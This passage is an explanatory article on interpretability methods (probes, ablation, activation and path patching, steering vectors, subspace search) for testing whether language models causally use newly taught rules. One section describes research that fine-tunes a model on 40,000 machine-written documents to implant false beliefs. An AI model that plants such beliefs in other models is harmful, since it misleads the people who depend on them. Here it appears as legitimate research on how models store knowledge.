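# Testing whether language models use newly taught rules by altering their internal representations

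## What does it mean for a model to adopt a new rule?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given a passage. People can teach a model a rule that was not in its original training, such as that every sum is one higher than usual, and the model will often answer new questions as the rule requires. But it may not have used the rule to compute those answers, because other processes can produce the same ones. To find out, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, look for the internal pattern that seems to represent the rule, alter it, and check whether the model's later answers change as they should if the model is using the rule.

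### How a transformer produces an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. They usually learn by predicting the next word, as Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, to improve its predictions. After training, the weights stay the same for every prompt.

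The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The list that the network computes at one layer and one position in the text is an activation. The running activation at a position is the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the step from one layer to the next is

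$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part of that layer has added its output. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, information from an early layer can persist to the end even if no later layer uses it.

Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head compares a "query" computed there with "keys" computed at that position and earlier ones. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one and uses them to add a weighted mix of "values" from those positions to the stream. In the prompt "3+3=", the token "=" doesn't indicate which numbers to add, so attention heads have to bring that information to its position. The other part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron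 (MLP), works on each position separately. Barez and colleagues describe its usual role as transforming features and retrieving factual knowledge.

At the last position, the model converts the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token, and the model either picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the most probable answer changes from 6 to 7, the logit of "7" has risen above that of "6". Experimenters often measure the difference between the two logits because it can change considerably before the answer does.

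### Where a taught rule could reside

An experimenter can teach a model a rule by stating it in the prompt ("add one to every sum") or by giving examples ("1+1=3, 2+2=5"). This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. Anything the model has learned about the rule must therefore be in the activations at the positions of the instruction or the examples, and it does not carry over to a new conversation.

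*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes in detail a simple case in which models with three to four billion parameters (weights) learn from up to twelve examples which of two labels goes with which kind of sentence. The model uses the examples in the prompt as a lookup table. It computes the new sentence's class, then about ninety attention heads in the upper layers compare this class with the stored ones and copy the labels of those that match. If this case is typical, a demonstrated rule may not be stored in any single place. The heads would produce its effect by combining information from several positions when the model answers.

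Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, and the change persists across conversations. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to implant false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents consistent with a claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Such training can alter many layers at once, so nobody knows in advance where the new content will be stored.

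Weight editing is more surgical: a method computes a change to selected weights so that a given subject leads to a new answer. Here the experimenter does know where the change is. That knowledge guarantees little about the rest of the network. When Slocum and colleagues applied an editing method to the same claims, the edited model mostly failed to carry them into indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whereas the fine-tuned model and a model with the claim in its prompt usually succeeded. (These were facts and not rules, but a fact with consequences has some of a rule's reach.)

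### Why the rule has to be new

If a prompt demonstrates ordinary addition and then asks for 3+3, the answer 6 doesn't show whether the model used the demonstrations, because it had already learned that answer in its original training. Ye, Jia and Ren studied off-by-one addition in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025). There, the taught rule gives 7 and recall gives 6, so the answer at least distinguishes the rule from recall.

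In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) generalise the idea by treating a task as a function $f_w$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $y$ under background conditions $w$. For addition, $w$ includes the number base. If the procedure stays the same but $w$ changes from base 10 to base 9, 14+15 becomes 30, whereas memorised sums would give 29. Across 11 tasks, the models tested, including GPT-4, mostly scored above chance on the altered version but well below their scores on the standard one. Those models are long out of date, but the design is still used. It includes a comprehension check, a much easier question such as which number follows a given one in base 9, so that experimenters don't mistake a misread instruction for an inability to calculate.

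An altered rule may still appear in the training data. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their rules are absent from it, and base-9 arithmetic does appear in books. Experimenters who want a stronger guarantee that a rule is new to the model invent words and choose their meanings at random for each prompt.

### Other ways to reach the right answer

A model can appear to follow a rule by copying from a demonstration, as well as by recall. In ordinary tests the copied answer and the rule's answer are often the same, so Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built prompts for which they differ. In one of these, made-up words take the ending "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt includes examples of three of the four combinations, among them "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to complete "big many wug". Applying the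 definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the endings from the nearest example gives wug-or-um. Of 17 models, six put at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability on the copied one, and eight put at most 30% there. Size does not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B, with 12 billion parameters, copies, while the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B applies the definitions.

A shortcut is a different rule that gives the same answers as the taught one on the test items. In base 8, 57+24 is 103. Ordinary addition gives 81, and adding 22 to that also gives 103. Adding normally and then adding 22 works for every two-digit sum in which both columns carry, and Ye and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models infer something like this shortcut from examples. The shortcut fails on 25+16, where the base-8 answer is 43 but adding 22 to 41 gives 63. A model can solve 60+16 without any new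 rule, because the answer is 76 in either base. The meaning of a good score therefore depends on which sums the test contains.

Shortcuts like this also arise without anyone planning them. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models and people puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a transformation. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct output, but its stated rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. These values were arbitrary code numbers for the colours. About 27% of the correct outputs from OpenAI's o3 came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of those from people, although the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the human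 rules. These findings rely on the rules the models wrote down, which may not match what they computed.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) avoids that weakness by planting the shortcut. During training, a visible signal in the written working always agreed with the answer, and at test time the experimenters broke that link. In one version, the model that worked from the full written trace then got 7.0% of items right and gave the planted signal as its answer on 92.7%.

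The simplest alternative explanation for a model's apparent use of a new rule is a bias toward one answer. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, close to its end, or common in the training data. After three positive examples and then a negative one, nearly 90% of its predictions were "negative". Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested an extreme case of the first bias, using eight demonstrations all labelled "cat". Six models then scored 12% or less on descriptions of dogs, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, fell to zero from 86% with balanced labels. On a test containing only cats, the same bias would have produced high scores, and the models would have appeared to have learned the task.

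Such biases persist in current systems, including reasoning models, where *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds extreme preferences for "yes" or "no". To account for this, the paper scores the items whose correct answer is "yes" separately from those whose correct answer is "no", and reports the lower score. A model that always answers "yes" then gets 0%, whereas its average over a balanced test would be 50%.

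### What a probe can and cannot show

Better test items rule out particular rival explanations of a model's answers, but only those that researchers have thought of. Researchers can instead examine the model's activations for a representation, a pattern that varies with some piece of information, such as whether the condition in a rule holds. To look for one, they train a probe, a small model that predicts the information from an activation $h$, usually by a weighted sum $Wh + b$. The probe does not change the activations. If it predicts well on prompts outside its training set, the activations encode the information.

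Even this modest conclusion needs a safeguard, since a flexible enough probe can fit almost anything. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels, as a control task, and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones provides little evidence that the model represents the property being probed. A probe may also rely on something correlated with its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech.

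The larger difficulty is that information can sit in the residual stream without any later layer reading it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how far a probe can mislead. They trained small transformers to report a single digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, at position $D$. The textbook formula is

$$y = \lfloor N / B^D \rfloor \bmod B$$

The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base that they had not trained on. Probes at the token for $D$ recovered two intermediate values in the formula, $B^D$ perfectly and the quotient $N/B^D$ almost as well, but the output positions did not use the quotient from that token. Darade and Thorat showed this by replacing what the output positions read from the token with what they would have read in another prompt. When the other prompt had a different $N$ or a different $B$, no answer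 changed. When it had a different $D$, 99.84% of answers switched to the other prompt's answer. If the output positions had been reading the quotient there, changing $N$ or $B$ would have changed answers too, so they were reading only the digit position. The probes also did surprisingly well on untrained networks with random weights. The networks may still do the division at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat did not analyze in detail.

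A weak probe result is also poor evidence that a position does not matter. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports positions in the middle layers where a probe recovered little about the count, yet altering the activations flipped the model's answer. A probe's weights also do not show which parts of an activation pattern affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed that output far more often than removing features that only the probe relied on.

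### Encoded, used and inert

A representation is used for a given question if it plays a causal part in producing the answer, and inert if it is encoded but plays no such part. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that it depends on context. The same representation can be used for one question and inert for another, as the paper found with word layouts that models had encoded from a prompt.

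A test of a taught rule aims to establish whether a model has causally adopted the rule, which is a stronger condition than following it in behaviour. Let $r(x)$ be the answer that rule $r$ gives to question $x$. A model follows the rule in its behaviour if its answers match $r(x)$ on the questions asked. It has causally adopted the rule if its answers depend on a representation of $r$ in the way the rule requires. In the simplest case, replacing that representation with one of another rule $r'$, with everything else held fixed, should change the answer to $r'(x)$. For example, if a model has learned to add one to every sum, replacing "add one" with "add two" should change its answer to 3+3 from 7 to 8. An intervention that only stops the model from answering 7 is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the altered part of the model affects the answer.

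A model can answer every question correctly under a new rule without computing with the rule. For example, there are only a hundred sums of two single digits, so a model fine-tuned on all of them could store the off-by-one answers as a table and look them up instead of applying the rule.

Wrong answers are no easier to interpret. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 73.9% of trials where a model had given the wrong one. A model may also be able to state a rule that it does not apply. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) gave models that read both images and text sets of solved examples, each following either the rule "go by the object at the top" or the rule "go by the object at the bottom". Gemma-4-12B usually named the top/bottom rule when asked to explain the examples, but when asked to answer a new one,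 it went by the bottom object regardless of which rule the examples had followed.

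## How do researchers alter a representation and measure the effect?

To test for causal adoption, an experimenter changes something inside the model and checks whether the answer changes as it should under the rule. Suppose a prompt defines a number as "zarn" if it is divisible by 3, and instructs the model to answer "red" for zarn numbers and "blue" for all others. The model answers "red" for 9 and "blue" for 10. A probe can detect whether the number is zarn from a middle layer's representation at the number's position, but it can't establish whether the model uses that representation to choose the colour. Several interventions can test this. They differ in how precisely they alter the representation, and therefore in how much a changed answer reveals.

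### Removing information

In ablation, the experimenter replaces an activation with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and runs the later layers as usual. If the model then stops answering "red" for 9, it needed something in that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Later layers may never normally receive a row of zeros, and that alone may disrupt their computation. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for studying models that score other models' answers, also warns about this problem.

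The larger drawback is that ablation removes everything an activation encodes. The activation at 9 also encodes which number it is and that it is a number at all, and losing any of this information could make the model answer wrongly. Researchers can instead erase only the directions a probe uses to read one property, but the network may still rebuild the erased information. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) cites earlier work in which researchers erased grammatical information from early layers of BERT, an older language model, and later layers often recovered it.

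Erasure also yields no definite prediction about the model's answer. If an intervention erases the information about whether 9 is zarn, the model might answer at random or always answer "red". Davies and colleagues contrast erasure with interventions that set a property to a different, chosen value. Changing "zarn" to "not zarn" should produce "blue", which an experiment can check.

### Copying activations from another prompt

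Activation patching replaces an activation from one prompt with an activation from another, and it takes three runs. The experimenter first runs the donor prompt, which asks about 10, and saves its activations. The second run uses the base prompt, which asks about 9, and gives the model's normal answer. The third run uses the base prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one and lets the later layers continue. If the answer changes to "blue", the copied activation contained information that distinguishes 10 from 9 and that the later layers use. Repeating the third run across layers and positions shows where the model holds such information.

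The choice of donor determines what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates the parts of the network that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original sentence locates those that handle the language. A patch can't detect parts that process the donor and the original prompt in the same way. A patch from 10 into 9 therefore can't show where the model represents that the answer must be a colour.

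Some early experiments corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to its key words, rather than using a real contrasting prompt as the donor. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this method with swapping in a similar word. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak effect in the early-middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. On a different task, noise made a helpful attention head appear harmful. They tentatively suggest that noise pushes the network into states it doesn't normally enter, and they recommend word swaps.

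### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers can patch an activation in either direction between a "clean" prompt, on which the model shows some behaviour, and a "corrupted" one, on which it doesn't. Copying from corrupted to clean tests whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour. Copying from clean to corrupted tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour while everything else stays corrupted.

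Heimersheim and Nanda use a small imaginary circuit to show that these tests can disagree. Suppose a model produces an answer only if components A and B are both intact. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, but if both are corrupted, restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one does no damage. Real networks also have this kind of redundancy. When an experimenter disables certain heads, "backup" heads take over their job, and in one study they made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a model computed in two places whether 9 is zarn, ablating one of them might change very little, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that information.

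A sufficiency test can mislead when the patched activation comes from near the end of the network, because it already reflects the computation of every earlier layer. Copying the final activation at the last position from the 10 prompt will produce "blue" however the model computed that answer, because the activation contains little more than the answer itself. A patch can test whether the model uses the rule only if it is applied before the model has determined the colour.

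In the patch from 10 into 9, losing "red" suggests that the original activation was necessary, and gaining "blue" suggests that the new one was sufficient. With only two colours, the model can't do one without the other. If there were a third colour, it could lose "red" without gaining "blue", and only gaining "blue" would support the rule.

### Following a single route

A patch affects everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show how the information reached the answer. Statisticians have long faced a similar problem. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues,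 2020) applied this method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as mediators.

They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio. To measure an indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one component to the value it takes for "man", which is an activation patch. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the component at its "nurse" value. In GPT-2 small, on a related set of sentences, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

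Path patching narrows the intervention to one connection. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to trace how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". To measure how much one head directly affects a later component, the experimenter first runs the base prompt with that head set to its donor value and all other heads frozen at their base values, then records the later component's resulting value. In a final run, the experimenter sets the later component to this value, changes nothing else and measures the answer. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalized the technique into a way of stating which routes through a network matter.

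Path patching can distinguish a head that influences the colour directly from one that influences it only through a second head. Darade and Thorat used similar logic in their experiment on digits, replacing only the information that the output positions received from one token.

### Adding a direction

A steering vector needs no donor run at test time. The experimenter adds a fixed vector $v$, scaled by a number $\alpha$, to an activation:

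$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A common way to obtain $v$ is to average the activations for prompts of one kind and subtract the average for another. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) includes this among the methods it compares. In the zarn case, $v$ would be the average for non-zarn numbers minus the average for zarn numbers, and adding it to the activation at 9 should push the model towards "blue".

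Pushing a representation along a direction may change a model's answer even if the model doesn't ordinarily rely on that direction, because a large enough push can affect the answer in ways unrelated to the property being tested. The evidence is stronger when researchers correctly predict how the size of the effect will vary with the property. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied English verbs that allow both "give her a book" and "give a book to her". Verbs differ in how strongly they favour one form. Vectors extracted from example sentences made Llama-2-13B more likely to reuse the form in the examples, by an amount that varied with the verb's preference. The researchers then edited the preference encoded in each vector. When they reversed it, the relation between the verb's preference and the size of the effect also reversed. When they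 set it to the same extreme for every verb, the effect hardly varied with the verb's preference. A general disturbance seems unlikely to produce both results.

### Predicting a particular new answer

Vig and colleagues measured how much an intervention changed the output. The next methods tied the change more closely to a hypothesis about what the altered representation means.

The first, AlterRep, comes from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021). In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" stands outside the clause "the officers love" and so agrees with "skater". The researchers trained classifiers to find eight directions that separate words inside such clauses from words outside them. They then flipped the representation at the verb's position along those directions, so that it indicated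 "inside". If the model uses this information, it should now lean towards "are", to agree with "officers". In BERT-base, the probability of the wrong verb form rose by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7 of 12. When the two nouns were both singular or both plural, the intervention should have made no difference, and the researchers found no significant effect. Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but only changes in the middle layers had the predicted effect.

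*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) predicts the exact answer a network will give after an intervention, whereas AlterRep predicts only the direction of the change. In the paper's approach, called causal abstraction, researchers write down an algorithm the network might be following, match each intermediate quantity to a place in the network, and check that changing the quantity has the same effect in both. The paper's example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6, and the donor (4, 5, 6) gives 15. If some location holds the sum of the first two numbers, patching its value from the donor into the base should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

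Twelve is not the correct answer to either prompt. A patch that only carried over the donor's answer would give 15, one that did nothing would leave 6, and one that damaged the network could give anything. Only the hypothesised intermediate sum makes 12 likely. In a good test of a taught rule, the hypothesis also predicts a specific new answer that the obvious alternatives don't.

Geiger and colleagues also gave special weight to pairs of inputs for which the algorithm predicts a changed answer. When the predicted answer stays the same, a location that the model never uses would pass the test every time. For example, patching from 12 into 9 should leave the answer at "red", since both are zarn.

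### Swapping a learned subspace

Patching a whole activation moves many pieces of information together. Patching single neurons often fails too, because one neuron can help represent several things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two neurons that compute whether two inputs are both 1. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of both inputs, and the network outputs "true" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

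For the base input (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, and the answer is "false". For the donor input (1, 1), they hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true". If the first neuron represented the first input, copying its donor value of 0.60 into the base run should change the answer to "true". But the neurons then sum to 1.54, which is too low, and the answer stays "false". If the experimenter instead undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate from the donor, and rotates back, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true". This shows that the network represents the first input separately, across both neurons.

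In a large network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so distributed alignment search finds it by training. In the simplest version, which Arora and colleagues use, the learned subspace is a single direction $a$ of length one. The experimenter replaces the base activation's component along $a$ with the donor's and keeps the rest:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (a \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - a \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,a$$

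Training then looks for the direction that makes the predicted answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_a \; -\sum_{(\text{base},\,\text{donor})} \log p\,(y^* \mid \text{base prompt, with } h')$$

Here $y^*$ is the answer that the hypothesised rule gives after the swap. For base 9 and donor 10 it is "blue", for base 9 and donor 12 it is "red", and for base 10 and donor 9 it is "red". The model's weights stay frozen, and only $a$ changes. The same approach extends to larger subspaces by using several directions, and the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many to use.

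Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. In the best case, swapping the learned subspaces gave the predicted answer every time, while swapping the best-matching groups of whole neurons gave it 73% of the time. Their second experiment used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One subspace seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but closer analysis showed that it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. Likewise, a subspace that passes every zarn test might represent only the number, with the model working out divisibility later. Because the search optimises for changed answers, it can also find subspaces that produce them but aren't part of the model's normal computation, which a later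 section covers.

### Declaring the expected change

To train such a subspace, researchers need the predicted answer for every pair of prompts, which they usually get by running an algorithm they wrote beforehand. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the usual success measure uses only the algorithm's answer, not its inner steps. In their method, the researcher specifies only a list of the answers the property can produce and a rule for how the answer should change after a swap.

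One example is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The correct option, brown, is second, so the model answers "C". In the donor question, the correct option is fourth and the labels are K, B, Q and D. If the subspace encodes the position of the correct option, the swap should make the model answer "A", the fourth label in its own prompt. An answer of "D" would mean that the swap had transferred the donor's label instead.

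For the zarn rule, the list would be "red" and "blue", and the change would be "take the donor's colour". The researcher can also specify when the answer should not change. For example, a swap that changes whether the number counts as zarn should not affect the model's answer to a control question such as "Is 9 odd?"

The training targets come from the model's own probabilities on the donor prompt, even when its answer is wrong. Muratore and Mathis tested this on science questions. In pairs where the model had got the donor question wrong, it gave the donor's answer after the swap 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% when they trained the subspace on the correct answers. These targets suit a test of causal adoption well because the test concerns what the model represents, whether or not it is correct. If the model mistakenly treats 21 as not zarn, the swap should carry over the answer "blue".

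With equal data and training, the method performs about as well as distributed alignment search on a multiple-choice task but worse on questions about attributes of cities. With an added component, researchers can also request an answer without a donor. This succeeded on 94.8% of new requests in the multiple-choice task but only 63.7% in an addition task, where chance is 50%. The declared list can be hard to write. For example, the researcher has to solve the sums before listing which ones involve a carry. Muratore and Mathis also acknowledge that more than one subspace may pass the test.

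### Measuring the effect

The plainest measure is the flip rate, the share of patches after which the model's answer changes at all. Interchange accuracy is stricter, since it counts only patches after which the model gives the answer the proposed rule predicts:

$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{\text{patches followed by the predicted answer}}{\text{all patches}}$$

Suppose an experimenter patches "add two" into 100 prompts that teach "add one". If 90 answers change but only 30 are the ones "add two" requires, the flip rate is 90% and the interchange accuracy is 30%. The other 60 patches that changed the answer disrupted the model without giving it the other rule. The two measures are equal when there are only two possible answers and the prompt pairs are chosen so that the answer should always change.

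Both ignore any effect too small to tip the answer. For that reason, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers a measure based on the logit difference, LD, which is the score of one answer minus the score of another. The recovered fraction expresses how far a patch moves LD from its base value towards its donor value:

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

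$R$ is 0 if the patch had no effect on LD and 1 if it moved LD all the way to the donor's value. It can exceed 1, and it is negative if the patch moved LD away from the donor's value. Zhang and Nanda recommend this kind of measure over plain probability, which can miss components that work against the correct answer. *For What Reason?* (2026), on how models encode causation and antithesis, also reports normalised logit differences, between "able" and "unable".

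A high $R$ doesn't guarantee that the answer flips. If LD is 8 in the base run and −1 in the donor run, an $R$ of 0.75 leaves LD at 1.25, so the original answer still scores higher. $R$ is also unstable when the base and donor values are nearly equal, because its denominator is close to zero.

Another limitation of LD is that it compares only two answers and leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. An LD of −2 between "red" and "blue" means that "blue" is about 7.4 times as probable as "red". If the two words together have 95% of the probability, "blue" has about 84% and will be the model's answer. If the patch has damaged the model so that they have only 2%, "blue" has less than 2%, and the model will probably output a different word. LD and $R$ are the same in both cases, so researchers need to add up the probability of all the allowed answers before and after the intervention.

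Muratore and Mathis ran into this problem when they trained edits to switch a model between two possible sums, one with a carry and one without. They trained one version only to change the relative probability of the two sums, and a second version also to keep probability on them. With the first version, the model gave the intended sum a higher probability than the other 93.2% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the second. When the model could answer freely, the second version did better, succeeding 75.0% of the time compared with 63.7% for the first. The first version had moved much of the probability to numbers that were neither sum.

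### The zarn test with controls

In the zarn experiment, let LD be the score of "red" minus the score of "blue". Suppose it is 4 for the base prompt about 9, −4 for the donor prompt about 10, and −2 after the patch. Then

$$R = \frac{-2 - 4}{-4 - 4} = \frac{-6}{-8} = 0.75$$

The patch moved the model's LD three quarters of the way to the donor's. LD is now negative, so the answer has flipped from "red" to "blue". The table adds invented results for two controls.

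| Run | LD | R | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt (9) | 4 | 0 | red |
| Donor prompt (10) | −4 | 1 | blue |
| 9, patched from 10 | −2 | 0.75 | blue |
| 9, plus a random direction of equal size | 3.6 | 0.05 | red |
| 9, patched from an unrelated prompt | 2 | 0.25 | red |

For the random control, the experimenter measures how far the real patch moved the activation, then moves it equally far in a random direction. If that also produced "blue", the original flip might only show that the model is fragile. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a similar check with ten random subspaces, and none of the patterns matched their predictions. On the language tasks that Arora and colleagues assembled, random directions shifted the log odds between two answers by 0.01 to 0.05 on average, while learned directions shifted them by about 4 to 11.

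Part of that advantage comes from the flexibility of the search. Arora and colleagues also trained directions to produce arbitrary answers unrelated to the task, and counted only how much better each method did on the real task. By this measure, simple probe directions did better than learned ones in the six largest of nine models.

An unrelated donor is a stricter control in one respect, because the model really produced its activation, though for a prompt with no zarn number. In the table, patching from this donor lowers LD from 4 to 2. The patch from 10 lowered LD by 6, so perhaps a third of that drop came from losing information about 9, and the rest from gaining information about 10.

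The experimenter should also patch in the opposite direction, from 9 into 10, where the rule predicts "red". If every disturbance pushes this model towards "blue", the first patch will look like a success, but the reverse patch will fail to produce "red".

Even with clean controls, one pair of numbers leaves several explanations open. The patch may have changed parity, since 9 is odd and 10 is even. A donor of 11 would rule that out. The patch may also have carried over the number itself or the already chosen word "blue". Separating the condition from the chosen colour requires a design with four donors, which the next section describes.

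## What do interventions show about rules taught in the prompt?

When a prompt teaches a rule through examples, information about the rule has to move from the examples to the position where the model answers. In 2023 and 2024, groups led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd found that this information can be very compact. According to Ye and colleagues, that work showed that a small number of attention heads compress the examples into a single vector, which the groups called a task vector or a function vector. Researchers can transplant the vector into another prompt to trigger the same task. Most of the evidence came from one-step tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating English into French. Models learn these tasks in their original training, so the vector may only select a task that the model could already do. Later experiments used rules that models were less likely to have learned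 in training.

### How attention heads pass on "add one"

Ye and colleagues chose off-by-one addition because it joins a familiar step, ordinary addition, to an unexpected one. They first tested whether six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters could learn it from examples. Each model answered 100 questions with numbers up to 999. The correct answer never appeared among the example answers, so the models could not get it by copying. All six learned the rule to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight.

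To see how the model applies a new rule, the researchers tested Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers with 16 attention heads each, on single-digit sums. The base prompt taught the new rule (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=) and the donor prompt taught ordinary addition (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=). Using path patching, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the donor run and measured how far the model moved from "7" back towards "6". Ten heads had a direct effect of more than 2% on the final logits, and one of them, in layer 39, had an effect of 27%. The researchers then looked for the earlier heads that feed information to those ten.

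The search ended with 18 heads, which Ye and colleagues think cooperate as follows. At the "=" in "1+1=", the early layers have already prepared "2" as the next token, but the next token turns out to be "3". Eight "previous token" heads, in layers 29 to 38, look back from the "3" to the "=" before it and record the discrepancy at the position of the "3". When the model reaches the last "=" in the prompt, six "function induction" heads look at the answers in the examples, pick up this record and write the +1 step into the residual stream. Four "consolidation" heads in the last two layers then help to settle the answer. (One of the six function induction heads is in layer 25, before all eight of the heads that supposedly supply it, so it must get its information in some other way.)

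Function induction heads are named after induction heads, a well-known mechanism for copying. If "Llama 0" occurs early in a text and "Llama" appears again later, induction heads make the model more likely to predict "0" next. Function induction heads seem to carry over an operation rather than a token.

The researchers based this account on path patching and attention patterns, then tested it with ablation. With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma-2 9B answered 86% of off-by-one questions correctly. When they replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those heads' outputs from the ordinary-addition prompt, off-by-one accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

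Setting the six heads' outputs to zero had the same result. If the model can still add perfectly without these heads, the ordinary sum must come from elsewhere, and the six heads supply only the extra step. But the ablation doesn't show that the heads represent "add one", because the model falls back on the ordinary sum after any damage confined to the new step.

In the reverse test, the researchers tried to produce the +1 step in a prompt that didn't call for it. The prompt contained no addition, only "2=2" followed by "3=", which a model would normally complete with "3". The researchers added the outputs of nine heads from off-by-one prompts, using the original six heads and three with weaker effects. They tracked the logits of all ten digits and repeated the test for each starting digit. Together, the nine heads raised the logit of the next digit up, as the rule predicts.

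The heads contribute different parts of the step. For a starting digit $x$, the strongest head raises the logit of $x+1$, another lowers the logit of $x-1$, a third lowers the logit of $x$, and a fourth raises the logits of all digits above $x$. When the examples were instead off by two, minus one or minus two, several heads' effects changed to match, and the head in layer 25 contributed mainly to shifts of two. These changes are better evidence than the ablation, because general damage to the model would not vary with the size of the shift.

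Ye and colleagues found the same three groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, though the consolidation heads were less distinct in Mistral. In Llama-2, the heads' combined effect was closer to adding two than to adding one. That model gets only 6% of single-digit off-by-one questions right, so its heads may add one inaccurately.

The account is incomplete even for Gemma-2. In the full model, the logit of "6" minus the logit of "7" averaged 7.17 after ordinary examples and −1.26 after off-by-one examples. When the researchers kept only the heads they had identified, the difference after off-by-one examples was 0.56. The identified heads therefore recover

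$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = 78.4\%$$

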